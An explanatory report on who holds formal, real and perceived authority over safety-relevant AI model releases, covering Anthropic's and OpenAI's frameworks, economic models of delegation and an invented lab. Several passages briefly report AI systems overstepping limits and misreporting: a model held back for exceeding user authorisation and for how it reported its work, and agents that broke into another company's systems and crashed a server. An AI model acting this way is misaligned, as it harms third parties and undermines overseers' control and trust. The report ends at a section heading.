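# Who holds formal and perceived authority over safety-relevant releases at AI labs

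## What it means to have authority over a model release

Authority over a model release is the power to decide whether, when and to whom an AI company makes a model available, and with what safeguards. The labs that build the most capable models divide this power among executives, internal safety groups and boards of directors. Business partners and governments also hold some of it. The division matters most for models that could help someone build a weapon or break into computer networks, because a bad decision can hurt people who have no connection with the company. Much of the vocabulary for describing this division comes from organisational economics and agency law, which covers when one person can legally bind another.

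Alder is an invented lab with a new model that writes software well. The head of product proposes selling access from the first of the month. A testing team spends three weeks trying to make the model do dangerous things and finds that it can carry out most of a network intrusion with little help. A safety group of six senior staff reads the results and recommends holding the model back until Alder has a better filter for requests to help with intrusions. The chief executive reads a two-page summary, decides that the current filter is good enough and approves the launch. A committee of Alder's board could still order a halt, as OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee can, but it does not meet that week. The full board could dismiss the chief executive, and Alder's shareholders elect the board.

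Several people influenced the launch, though the chief executive is the obvious person to name as the one in charge because she approved it. She worked from two pages that other people had written, and the testing team had chosen which dangers to look for. The board committee could have stopped the launch but let it through by not meeting. The safety group never had the power to approve models, but Alder's largest customer believed all along that it had to approve every one, because a newspaper had once printed that.

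### From internal use to open weights

A release is any step that makes a model available beyond the team that built it. Typically, the company's other staff use the model first, then selected outsiders, perhaps a few trusted customers or testers. The public then gets access through an app or an API (an interface by which customers' software sends requests to a model on the developer's servers). Some developers also publish the weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, for anyone to download. In a withdrawal, the developer narrows or ends access that people already had.

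*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) describes six levels of access: fully closed, gradual or staged, hosted, cloud-based or API, downloadable, and fully open. A model used only by its developer's staff is at the closed end of that scale, and most people wouldn't call it released. It should still count because a capable model can do damage from inside the company. California's 2025 law on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose ones, covers internal use. According to the law firm DLA Piper (2025), developers must publish a framework explaining how they manage catastrophic risk from a model's internal use, including the risk that it circumvents oversight. They must also publish a transparency report by the time they deploy a new or substantially modified frontier model.

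A developer's power to withdraw a model varies with the stage of release. As long as outsiders reach the model through an interface that the developer controls, the developer can enforce rules of use, monitor customers and revoke access. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) describes this arrangement as structured access. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards for General-Purpose AI Systems* (2024) recommends beginning with a small group of deployers, because the developer can then update or shut down every hosted copy with little disruption if a problem turns up. For weights, it recommends a trial period of API access first, and publication only if the developer is confident that the model poses minimal systemic risk. The right to withdraw a model has almost no practical effect once its weights are public, because nobody can recall copies that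 others have made.

A release is safety-relevant if the decision about whether, when, to whom or with what safeguards to make it could noticeably change the chance of serious harm. Many releases do not meet this test. Releasing a model with a new dangerous capability does, and so does releasing an old model to a much wider public or removing one of its filters. The same test applies to decisions to delay or withdraw a model. Safety relevance is a matter of degree, and the California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) treats it that way, calling for care "proportional to the scale of the foreseeable risks".

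Authority over a model's release is separate from authority over what customers later do with it. In *Final Authority in AI Governance*, Wang (2026) accepts that the developer should have strong authority over releasing dangerous capabilities, but would give the final say over a particular business action to the company that takes it and bears the consequences.

Authority over a release can also lie in decisions made before the final approval. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) describes a release as the last of potentially hundreds of decisions. It calls for records of the earlier ones that made the release inevitable, such as which evaluations the lab ran and which incidents it classed as minor. If Alder's testing team had classed the intrusion result as minor, nobody above the team would have had a decision to make about it.

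### Who proposes, who approves and who checks

*Separation of Ownership and Control* (Fama and Jensen, 1983) splits the decision process of any organisation into four steps. Alder's launch fits these steps easily enough.

| Step | What it consists of | At Alder |
|---|---|---|
| Initiation | Drawing up proposals | The head of product proposes the launch |
| Ratification | Choosing which proposals go ahead | The chief executive approves it |
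| Implementation | Carrying out what the ratifier approved | Engineers open access to customers |
| Monitoring | Measuring how decision-makers perform and rewarding them accordingly | The board reviews the chief executive's record |

Fama and Jensen group initiation with implementation as "decision management", and ratification with monitoring as "decision control". They argue that organisations whose managers do not bear most of the financial consequences of their decisions survive partly because different people manage and control each decision. At the top, a board of directors usually provides this separation. In their account, boards always have the power to hire, fire and set the pay of the top managers, and to ratify and monitor important decisions.

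Fama and Jensen's theory is limited when applied to safety because it treats control as a way to protect "residual claimants", the people (in a large company, its shareholders) who receive what is left after the firm has paid everyone else. The victim of a network intrusion has no such claim, so a board could diligently protect the shareholders' money and still approve a dangerous model. The public benefit corporation (PBC) is one legal form that addresses this gap. It is a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside the shareholders' interests.

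Some rights also don't fit clearly into the four steps. Alder's safety group has a right to advise, which falls somewhere between initiation and ratification and isn't binding. A veto is the power to delay or forbid a release that someone else has approved. A right of reversal is the power to undo a release that has already happened. The right to appoint and remove the decision-maker is less direct. Its holder chooses who will decide next time, and may also influence the current decision if the decision-maker fears for her job.

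Rosenbacke and colleagues ask who inside a company can stop the training or deployment of a system, and they exclude anyone who can only recommend a stop, request a delay or publish concerns. They compare this to a rocket launch, where every station answers in turn and a single "no-go" holds the rocket. This is perhaps too dismissive of advice, because if a chief executive always follows her safety group's recommendations, an outsider will struggle to tell them from a veto. But she can stop following them whenever she likes, and the group then has no way to stop a release.

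The authority to stop work can also depend on how long the stop lasts. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) describes a design for a single national project to build artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most human intellectual work). Any member of staff with an urgent concern could trigger a first halt, but longer pauses would need sign-off from increasingly senior people, so a junior engineer might be able to stop training for an hour but have very little say over a month-long pause. Before training resumed, the technical team would have to give the board a safety case, an evidence-based argument that continuing posed no intolerable risk. The board would make reversible, lower-risk decisions by simple majority and potentially irreversible ones by supermajority.

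### Formal authority and real authority

Formal authority is the right to make a decision under a law, charter, contract or written company policy. For releases, the most important policy is usually the developer's safety framework, which states which dangerous capabilities the developer tests for, what safeguards they require and who approves the result. For example, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, calls its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. Anthropic issued the first version in September 2023 and version 3.4 in July 2026, its fifth of that year, so anyone who relies on such a text has to check the date. California's law makes changes somewhat easier to track by requiring developers who make a "material modification" to a framework to publish the new text with a justification within 30 days, though DLA Piper points out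 that the law doesn't define the term.

Even an up-to-date framework may not establish who decides. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which scores these frameworks, quotes one developer's rule that the "Executive Officers (or their delegates)" make the final decision on deployment. Because the rule allows delegates, a reader cannot tell from it which person will make the next decision. The evaluators gave that developer 75% for having defined go/no-go protocols and 0% for a management-level risk committee, which they found no mention of.

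Real authority is effective control over decisions, regardless of who has the formal right to make them. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) traces the gap between formal and real authority to differences in information. A superior can always overrule a subordinate, but has little reason to if the subordinate knows far more and wants roughly the same things.

In their model, a superior has the formal right to choose among several projects, and a subordinate investigates them for her. The projects look alike to anyone who has not investigated, and for each party at least one would be a serious mistake. The superior has probability E of learning what every project is worth, and the subordinate has probability e. Each can raise that probability by working harder, but each further increase takes more effort than the last. If the superior is informed, she picks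 the project she prefers. If only the subordinate is informed, she accepts his proposal. If neither is informed, neither wants to choose blindly, so no project goes ahead. The subordinate's real authority is therefore (1 − E)e, the probability that he is informed and she is not.

A busy chief executive might be informed about 30% of decisions (E = 0.3) and a full-time testing team about 90% (e = 0.9). The executive's knowledge then settles 30% of decisions, and the team's settles 63% (0.7 × 0.9). In the other 7% (0.7 × 0.1), neither is informed. The executive holds all the formal authority but less than half as much real authority as the team.

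The 63% is only partly a loss to her. Aghion and Tirole include a measure of congruence, α, which in a simple version of the model is the probability that both parties prefer the same project. If her favourite project is worth B to her, her expected payoff is EB + (1 − E)eαB, minus the cost of her own effort. With an illustrative α of 0.8, she accepts the project she would have chosen herself in 50.4% of all cases, and one she would have rejected had she known more in 12.6%.

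E and e also depend on each other. The superior investigates less when the subordinate is diligent and shares her aims, and the subordinate works less hard when he expects her to overrule him. A chief executive who resolves to read everything may therefore end up with a testing team that finds less. The subordinate may also keep quiet, because in the model he gains from helping her become informed only if her favourite project would give him more than a fraction e of the benefit he would get from his own. If e is 0.9, her project would have to give him more than 90% of that benefit.

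Overload and urgency shift real authority to subordinates. Aghion and Tirole show that when time is short, a superior makes only a cursory check, or none if she trusts the subordinate enough. A rival's surprise launch could put a lab's chief executive in that position.

One assumption in Aghion and Tirole's model fits AI releases badly. In the basic version, the uninformed superior accepts the subordinate's proposal because his favourite project is never worse for her than doing nothing. But releasing an AI model that enables a mass-casualty attack is far worse than doing nothing. Aghion and Tirole deal with this problem in a footnote. Suppose that one of the possible projects would harm the superior, and that the subordinate has "hard" information, which she can verify once he hands it over. She can then refuse to approve anything until he produces evidence that rules out the harmful project,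 so her formal authority has value even though she knows nothing herself. A safety framework that makes approval conditional on test results works in much the same way. But test results are hard information only to the extent that the approver can check them, and Alder's chief executive, with her two pages, could check very little.

Aghion and Tirole also consider a superior who lets the subordinate go ahead without prior approval and can stop the project afterwards, though stopping it causes some loss. She will stop it only when letting it continue would do more damage, so she lets smaller disagreements pass. A board committee that can halt a release after launch is in a similar position. Halting does little damage while a few testers have access, and much more after thousands of businesses have built products on the model. Once the weights are public, the release cannot be fully reversed.

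Nobody outside a lab can observe E or e. Aghion and Tirole suggest counting how often superiors overrule subordinates, with a correction for proposals that subordinates never make because they expect a refusal. Rosenbacke and colleagues are stricter and call a power to stop that nobody has used or tested "a claim, not a fact". The two positions are hard to reconcile because an unused veto may be empty, or staff may respect it so much that they never propose anything it would block. A count of vetoes would be the same in both cases, so telling them apart requires a test of the veto or a record of proposals that changed after a challenge.

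### Perceived authority and the law of agency

Perceived authority is the power over a decision that outsiders believe a person or body has. Alder's customer believed the safety group had a veto, which it did not, and outsiders can just as easily overlook a committee that has one. Fama and Jensen give some reason to doubt that the chief executive decides everything, which is probably the most common guess. They concede that a single manager seems to dominate some companies, but they expect that this more often reflects skill in working with the company's controls than success in suppressing them. They also note that the financial press regularly reports boards removing executives who had looked dominant.

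The law has a concept similar to perceived authority but narrower, called apparent authority. The usual reference is the American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006), from a summary of American agency law by judges, lawyers and scholars. Under section 2.01, an agent has actual authority when she reasonably believes, from what the principal (the person or company she acts for) has conveyed to her, that the principal wants her to act as she does. Under section 2.03, she has apparent authority when a third party reasonably believes that she may act for the principal and "that belief is traceable to the principal's manifestations", meaning something the principal said or did. Both tests require a reasonable belief that traces back to the principal, but as Open Casebook's *Apparent Authority* (2024) explains, actual authority depends on the agent's belief and apparent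 authority on the third party's.

Suppose Alder's head of policy promises a government agency that Alder will hold its model back for sixty days. If the chief executive had told her to offer a delay, she had actual authority. If the chief executive had privately told her to promise nothing, but had written to the agency that she speaks for Alder on release dates, she had apparent authority, and Alder may have to keep the promise. If the agency believed her only because she sounded sure of herself, she had neither. The Ninth Circuit's *4.6 Apparent Agency*, a model jury instruction from a US federal appeals court, states that apparent agency can never arise solely from the acts of the alleged agent. It also requires the other side to show that it relied on the appearance to its detriment and was reasonably justified in doing so.

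Apparent authority can outlast actual authority. Under the American Law Institute's section 3.11, it ends only when the third party can no longer reasonably believe that the actual authority exists. If Alder dismisses its head of policy on Monday and tells no one, the agency may still be able to hold Alder to what she promises on Tuesday. However, American courts generally limit the authority that comes with a corporate office to the ordinary course of business. There is no clear boundary to what counts as ordinary, and a promise to keep a flagship product off the market for two months could fall on either side.

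Perceived authority is much broader than this. It includes beliefs that are unreasonable, that come from a newspaper or a rumour, or that concern a decision creating no legal obligation towards anyone. An official who wrongly thinks that Alder's safety group can block a launch will spend weeks persuading that group. No court would treat the group's assurances as binding on the basis of that belief alone, but the official has still lost the weeks, and perhaps the chance to persuade the chief executive. Mistakes of this kind are discussed at length in bargaining theory, where "ratification" means approval of a negotiator's agreement by those who can bind the organisation. Fama and Jensen use the word for choosing among proposals inside the organisation. The sixty days might need the chief executive's ratification, in the bargaining sense, before they commit Alder to anything, and the agency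 might not know that.

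## Executives who decide and safety groups that advise

In their safety frameworks, Anthropic and OpenAI both leave the final decision on a release to executives, while safety specialists collect the evidence and give advice. Anthropic's framework is fairly precise about which executives decide. OpenAI has two framework texts, and the one it wrote for regulators does not identify anyone.

### The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer at Anthropic

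Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* bases its approval process on a Risk Report. Anthropic publishes one every three to six months, covering its public models and the riskier of its internal ones. In-house experts assess the risks and write a draft, other staff look for weaknesses in it, and Anthropic usually asks trusted outsiders for comments. The draft and feedback then go to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is responsible for implementing the policy. The two of them make "the ultimate determination" about whether the risk assessment is adequate and about "any downstream deployment or development plans". Afterwards, the decision, the report and the internal feedback go to the board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body with no financial stake in Anthropic that elects some of the directors.

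Approval of the report by Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) is normally enough, but the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve it if a marginal risk analysis "plays a major role" in a decision to go ahead. In such an analysis, Anthropic might argue that a risky model is acceptable because rivals already offer models that are just as dangerous, so its own adds little risk. The RSO, one of the two people whose power this exception limits, probably decides whether it applies, because the policy gives the RSO the job of making "judgment calls on policy interpretation and application".

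Risk Reports are also not timed to releases, so Anthropic may launch several models between reports. For those launches, the relevant clause is the one that lists "approving relevant model development or deployment decisions" among the RSO's duties. Anthropic promises to publish a separate analysis when it publicly deploys a model significantly more capable than any whose risks it has already analysed. The policy does not require the board to approve that analysis or see it before the launch.

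The policy also has no rule for a disagreement between the chief executive and the RSO. The most natural reading is that both must agree, which would give each a veto. The RSO's veto would be much weaker if the chief executive could replace the RSO, and the policy does not specify who appoints or removes the RSO.

The policy does not name the RSO either. In October 2024, *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy* announced that Jared Kaplan, the chief science officer, would take over the post from Sam McCandlish, the chief technology officer. Both were co-founders who already held senior technical jobs, whereas a bank's chief risk officer normally has no part in running the business whose risks she checks. A co-founder can probably refuse a chief executive more easily than a compliance manager could, but also has more reason to want the model released.

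Earlier versions of the policy gave executives less discretion. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, reports that in the first version Anthropic committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next capability level. Anthropic also promised in that version to appoint an RSO, and repeated the promise in version 2.2 of May 2025. According to the changelog, Anthropic reduced the board's role in October 2024 by deciding not to have it approve evaluations in advance, because the most accurate tests change too often.

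The largest change came with the rewrite of February 2026. Anthropic now separates what it plans to do whatever its rivals do from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and it no longer commits to following the industry-wide recommendations unilaterally. It argues that if one developer pauses while others carry on, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace. The rewrite also shifted power inside the company. Missing safeguards were once enough, at least on paper, to stop the company from going ahead, but now the chief executive and the RSO judge whether the benefits of doing so justify the risks.

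Some fixed commitments remain, mostly for models that could automate AI research. If Anthropic has such a model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it promises to delay until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the catastrophic risks. It also promises to delay if every competitor at that level can make such an argument and Anthropic's own protections fall short of theirs. Anthropic itself judges whether these conditions hold, and it concedes that it will often lack the information to be sure.

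The LTBT gained some influence in the April revision, which let it request an outside review of a Risk Report and approve the reviewers, according to Anthropic's version history (2026). It can therefore get a second opinion that management did not ask for. Outside the marginal-risk case, the policy doesn't let it stop the release while it waits.

### OpenAI's two frameworks

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) gives the advisory role to the Safety Advisory Group (SAG), a group of leaders from across the company. The SAG recommends which safeguards a model needs, and "OpenAI Leadership can approve or reject these recommendations". The board's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) oversees those decisions and can require OpenAI to halt a release. *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI's announcement of the framework, says that the SAG may recommend approving deployment, evaluating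 the model further or strengthening protections, and that its guidance then goes to leadership "for final decisions".

The SAG makes some decisions itself earlier in the process. It approves the threat models, which describe how a particular capability could lead to severe harm. Not For Private Gain (2026), a group critical of OpenAI's 2025 restructuring, reads the framework as also making the SAG responsible for determining whether a model has crossed a capability threshold and whether its safeguards suffice. A model that reaches the "High" threshold needs safeguards before OpenAI deploys it, and one that reaches "Critical" needs them even during development. If the SAG finds that a model has crossed a threshold, leadership therefore has a new requirement to deal with. This gives the SAG a good deal of what Aghion and Tirole would call real authority, even though leadership makes the final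 decision.

The summer of 2026 tested how firmly the thresholds bind leadership. For Critical cyber capability, the framework requires OpenAI to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported in August that the company had paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run (training by trial and reward) and was preparing another version of the framework. OpenAI restarted the run on 28 August. On 1 September, its *Path to Astra* designated the Astra model as Critical in cybersecurity, the first OpenAI model to reach that level. Not For Private Gain objects that OpenAI did this without first updating the framework, and that it improvised the safeguards instead of taking them from an existing standard. Whether OpenAI kept to its own rule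 depends on whether the measures it adopted in August count as a specified standard, and OpenAI also made that judgment.

The April 2025 text was still in force in September 2026. OpenAI had by then also published its *Frontier Governance Framework*, released in May 2026 to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union. Under that framework, a model "may be approved for continued development and internal use" and "may be deployed" if the remaining risk is acceptable, but the text does not identify who gives the approval. OpenAI documents why it considers the risk acceptable, "as informed by recommendations" from the SAG and external experts, "as available and appropriate".

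The section on responsibility doesn't help much, because it assigns legal compliance to companies without identifying the people who make decisions. OpenAI OpCo LLC is responsible for complying with the Californian law, and OpenAI Ireland Limited is responsible for complying with the EU's code of practice. The Irish company's board oversees systemic risk for EU purposes. For more detail on deployment, the section refers readers to an appendix of the Preparedness Framework. Readers of the document that OpenAI has designated as its framework under Californian law therefore have to consult the Preparedness Framework to learn who decides.

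The Preparedness Framework and the Frontier Governance Framework also attach different consequences to the same finding. Both describe, in almost identical words, a model that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. Under the Preparedness Framework, such a model triggers the halt on development. The Frontier Governance Framework classes it as "Tier 3" and applies the general rule that OpenAI does not deploy a model with unacceptable risk unless further mitigation reduces the risk sufficiently. Not For Private Gain calls the newer text "watered-down". It says the text also omits the SAG's responsibility for thresholds and safeguards and mostly covers models that OpenAI has deployed externally.

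OpenAI (2026) had already addressed this criticism when it published the newer document, describing the Preparedness Framework as "the foundation" of its approach, including practices that go beyond the law. Critics suspect that OpenAI is preparing to drop those practices, but they can't conclude this from the text alone. A company might keep a legally enforceable document short to limit its liability. But if that was the reason, OpenAI chose to leave most of the SAG's powers out of the text that carries legal penalties.

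The companies also differ in who controls the rules. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the RSO propose changes to the policy, and the board approves them in consultation with the LTBT. The board therefore has more formal control over the policy than over most releases under it. At OpenAI, the SAG, several named offices and the executive leadership may propose changes to the Frontier Governance Framework, and the legal department runs the process. OpenAI presents material changes to the SSC and the Irish board "for oversight", but the framework has no rule on who approves them.

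| Framework | Who recommends | Who decides | Who must know | Who can reverse | Is a person named? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy 3.4 (July 2026) | In-house experts draft the Risk Report, other staff comment | Chief executive and RSO, plus board and LTBT if marginal risk plays a major role | Board and LTBT, promptly after approval | No rule in the text | No, offices only |
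| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework 2 (April 2025) | SAG | "OpenAI Leadership" | SSC, as overseer | SSC can require a halt, under the 2025 restructuring agreements | No, bodies only |
| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework (May 2026) | SAG and external experts, "as available and appropriate" | No decider given | SSC and Irish board, for material changes to the framework | No rule in the text | No, offices only |

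### Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and developers in China

Google DeepMind has, at least in the past, given the decision to a committee. Its *Frontier Safety Framework* of February 2025, since replaced, allowed general deployment of a model that had reached a dangerous capability level only after "the appropriate corporate governance body" had found the safety case adequate. For a related step, approving the response when a model set off an early warning, it gave as examples the company's AGI Safety Council, its Responsibility and Safety Council, and Google's Trust & Compliance Council. A council that must approve a safety case does more than advise, because it can block a release by withholding approval. The weakness of the deployment clause was that it did not specify which body would decide.

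*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by the evaluation organisation METR, compares the twelve frameworks that developers had published by December 2025. All twelve contained some provision for accountability. Nine, including those of Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI, set conditions for halting a planned deployment. Amazon and xAI were among the four developers whose frameworks set no conditions for halting development.

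A condition for halting limits the decision-maker only if someone else determines whether the model has met it, and the extracts in the METR comparison vary on this point. Meta commits to stopping development if a model "is assessed to have reached the critical risk threshold" and Meta cannot mitigate the risk, but that sentence does not identify who makes the assessment. In Amazon's framework, once tests show that a model has crossed a critical threshold, "the development team will apply appropriate safeguards", so the people who built the model also fix it. Microsoft sorts capabilities into four levels of risk, from low to critical, and uses the result to inform decisions about mitigation and deployment. xAI describes thresholds and procedures that it "may utilize", so it does not commit to using them. These clauses concern thresholds, and a company may assign final approval elsewhere in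 its framework. The appendix to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* collects quotations on decision-making from each of the twelve frameworks and is the best place to compare their wording as of late 2025.

None of the twelve developers was based in China. Chinese labs may well have internal rules about who approves a model, but in December 2025 an outsider could not look them up in a published framework of this kind.

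### How the frameworks scored on governance

Six researchers at SaferAI, an organisation that rates how AI companies manage risk, wrote *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. They scored the same twelve developers against 65 weighted criteria, adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance. For each of the 780 pairs of company and criterion, they give a percentage, the supporting quotations, their reasoning and a suggested improvement. The criteria cover identifying risks, analysing them, treating them and governing the whole process. Governance includes decision-making, advice and challenge, audit, board oversight, risk culture and transparency.

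Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. The median for governance was 20%. The researchers also calculated a "peer ceiling", the score of an imaginary company that matched the best of the twelve on every criterion. For governance, the ceiling was 75%, which was 55 percentage points above the median and the widest gap of the four categories. Most of what good governance would require on paper had therefore already appeared in one company's framework or another, and other companies could have copied it.

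The criterion closest to Anthropic's RSO is whether a developer has a dedicated executive risk officer. Anthropic scored 75% on it. G42, Cohere and Microsoft each scored 25% for mentioning a similar role without detail, and the median was zero. This implies that the other eight developers, including OpenAI and Google DeepMind, described no such officer in their frameworks. Seven of the twelve scored zero on internal audit. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* also reports that most developers use phrases such as "may consider" for serious steps like pausing development, and that it is unclear who makes the final decision or holds a veto.

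These figures measure what companies have written down. The researchers acknowledge that documented commitments may not reflect practice, that they scored the presence of commitments and not their quality, and that scoring involves judgement. A lab with an elaborate framework that everybody ignored would score higher than one with a cautious chief executive and a vague framework. The overall percentage is also a poor guide to who controls releases, because it combines the allocation of authority with other matters, such as how a company models risks.

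Anthropic's score is out of date because version 2.2 of its policy was in force when the study appeared, and Anthropic has since issued a complete rewrite and four revisions. All of them kept the RSO, so the 75% for a risk officer might still be about right, but the 34% is not a rating of the current policy. OpenAI kept its 2025 Preparedness Framework and added a second document that the study could not have covered. The researchers found that some earlier revisions by developers weakened commitments without a clear justification, and they recommend change logs so that outsiders can tell sensible adjustments from weakened commitments.

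### Who held back GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI announced that it would not release a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, to the public. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" in staying within the scope of what users had authorised and in how it reported back on its work, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. Jain said GPT-6.1 Astra was less lazy than its predecessors, but that the training that makes a model persist when a task gets difficult can also make it overstep.

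Jain explained the decision, but nothing in OpenAI's frameworks indicates that Jain made it. The Frontier Governance Framework lists the head of safety systems among the people who may propose changes to the document, but it doesn't state that the role has any power to approve or refuse a release. Jain's statement didn't identify the decision-maker. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) said that "we" are pacing releases and holding back models like GPT-6.1 Astra when more time is necessary. The public record therefore attributes the decision only to OpenAI as a company, without naming a person or committee.

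Based on the table, we would expect that the SAG advised and leadership decided while the SSC watched. That may be what happened, but other sequences fit the record equally well. The SSC might have asked for a delay. Leadership might have decided for its own reasons before the SAG finished its review. The model might have failed an internal test, so nobody proposed the launch or had to refuse it. An official who wanted to speed up or delay the release would need to approach different people in each case.

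Jain's reasons make it harder to guess what part the SAG played. The Preparedness Framework tracks three kinds of capability, which are biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Jain objected to the model's behaviour, and the statement did not mention a capability threshold, so the decision may have come from a newer process. OpenAI wrote in November that it had strengthened its alignment requirements since July, and that a model now needs a safety review before it can advance from research to internal use and from there to the public. It added that its determinations "may be reviewed with our Safety Advisory Group". That wording is looser than the Preparedness Framework, in which the SAG makes recommendations that leadership approves or rejects, and it would be true even if the SAG saw only some of the decisions. However, the wording comes from a blog post, which does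 not amend the framework, and OpenAI may have meant nothing by the change.

The episode shows that OpenAI will hold back a finished model on safety grounds and accept the commercial cost, but it leaves unclear whether an adviser made the company do so.

### Whether an adviser needs a veto

The case against purely advisory groups is that the chief executive can ignore them. Advisers who expect to be ignored may soften their recommendations in advance, and the written record will then make it look as if everyone agreed.

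But an executive who overrules a written warning takes a risk. If the warning becomes public, she has to explain herself to regulators, staff and customers, and if the model then causes harm, the document may end up in court. She will overrule the advice only if the gain from releasing now is greater than the expected loss from exposure, or G > pC, where p is the probability that the warning becomes public and C is her loss if it does. If, for example, G is 100 and C is 300 in the same units, she follows the advice once p exceeds one third. A 20% chance of exposure gives an expected loss of 60, so she releases the model, while a 50% chance gives an expected loss of 150, so she waits.

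On this account, a safety group without a veto can still have considerable power, but that power depends on things the group doesn't control. A surprise launch by a competitor raises G, so the group's advice, unlike a veto, has the least influence when the company is in the greatest hurry. The executive can also lower p by asking for advice in conversation instead of in writing, or by showing the document to fewer people.

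Under Anthropic's policy, an executive who dismissed a serious safety objection would have to assume that many people knew. Anthropic must send the internal feedback on a Risk Report to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust along with the decision. It shares the unredacted report with at least 200 employees and a minimally redacted version with all regular-clearance staff. Until July 2026, the policy required Anthropic to show the unredacted report to all regular-clearance staff, so fewer people probably see it now. Anthropic also promises not to impose non-disparagement terms that could discourage employees from raising safety concerns in public. Under its Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI documents its justification for accepting a risk and publishes details of its assessments when a model launches, but the framework does not commit it to publishing the Safety Advisory Group's recommendations.

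There is little evidence of how executives respond to safety advice. The best would be a list of recommendations and what leadership did with each one, but neither Anthropic's policy nor the Frontier Governance Framework requires the company to publish such a list. The GPT-6.1 Astra decision could equally mean that executives listened to advice or that they reached the same conclusion on their own. The chair of the SSC has testified that his committee met no pushback when it formally asked for delays, but the SSC can require a halt, so its experience is weak evidence of how executives treat advisers who cannot. He also said that on many other occasions the committee's requests for more information had delayed a model. This is more relevant to advisers without the power to require a halt, since a persistent one might achieve something similar just by asking questions.

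The evidence that advice fails is not much stronger. According to Not For Private Gain, some critics accuse OpenAI of breaking California's AI safety law with its release of GPT-5.3-Codex. That accusation concerns compliance and doesn't show that the SAG objected and was overruled. The same report gives a more instructive case from the weeks before OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026. On 27 June, OpenAI's responders linked suspicious activity by agents to a cyber evaluation and advised that stopping it "was not required". After the agents crashed an internal server on 4 July, OpenAI patched it and resumed cyber evaluations three days later. In June, at least, the people giving the advice misjudged the danger, so they presumably would not have used a veto if they had held one.

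Executives can also weaken advisers without overruling them, by changing who works for them. Under the first version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the Preparedness team was to send the SAG regular reports on the evidence and on what the company should change. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, relays a *Financial Times* report that OpenAI disbanded that team in July 2026. OpenAI disputes this and says the team still exists. If the newspaper is right, the SAG kept its place in the framework but lost its main source of information, which would matter more in practice than most changes to its formal rights.

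About once a year, Anthropic commissions a third party to review whether it followed the main procedures in its Responsible Scaling Policy. The review does not cover whether the outcomes were right, so the reviewer could establish that a warning had reached the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, but would not judge whether they should have heeded it.

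## The OpenAI board committee that can halt a release

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) can stop a release that the company's executives have already approved. The committee belongs to the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company. Its power began in 2023 as a right of the whole board, and since October 2025 it has also been based on agreements between OpenAI and two state attorneys general.

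### From the whole board to a committee

In December 2023, shortly after its board briefly ousted Sam Altman as chief executive, OpenAI published the first version of its Preparedness Framework. The Straits Times reported that the new Safety Advisory Group (SAG) would send its recommendations to both Altman and the board. Altman and his leadership team would decide whether to release a model, but the board could reverse their decision and hold the model back.

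The SSC, which OpenAI set up in May 2024, was much weaker at first. According to Carrier Management (2024), it had 90 days to evaluate and develop OpenAI's safety practices before making recommendations to the board. Its members included Altman, chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, and head of security Matt Knight, so the committee was partly reviewing its own members' work.

The executives left the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) in September 2024, when OpenAI restructured it. OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) described the new SSC as "an independent Board oversight committee". Zico Kolter, who directs the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, became its chair. The other members were Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora; Paul Nakasone, a retired US Army general; and Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel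 of Sony. Company leadership would brief the committee on the safety evaluations for each major release. "Along with the full board", it would oversee launches and could delay one until OpenAI had addressed its concerns.

That phrase left unclear whether the four members could delay a launch by themselves or needed the rest of the board. In an update for the Paris AI summit of February 2025, OpenAI (2025) stated more simply that the SSC "has the authority to delay a release until safety concerns are resolved". The nonprofit's board set out the committee's powers in a written consent of 15 September 2024, which would settle the question. Critics have asked OpenAI to publish it.

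OpenAI also announced in September 2024 that the SSC would approve a new safety framework with criteria for launches. Under the Frontier Governance Framework of 2026, OpenAI presents the committee with material changes "for oversight". Approving the rules is a stronger right than overseeing changes to them, although these may be different documents with different purposes.

### What the attorneys general obtained

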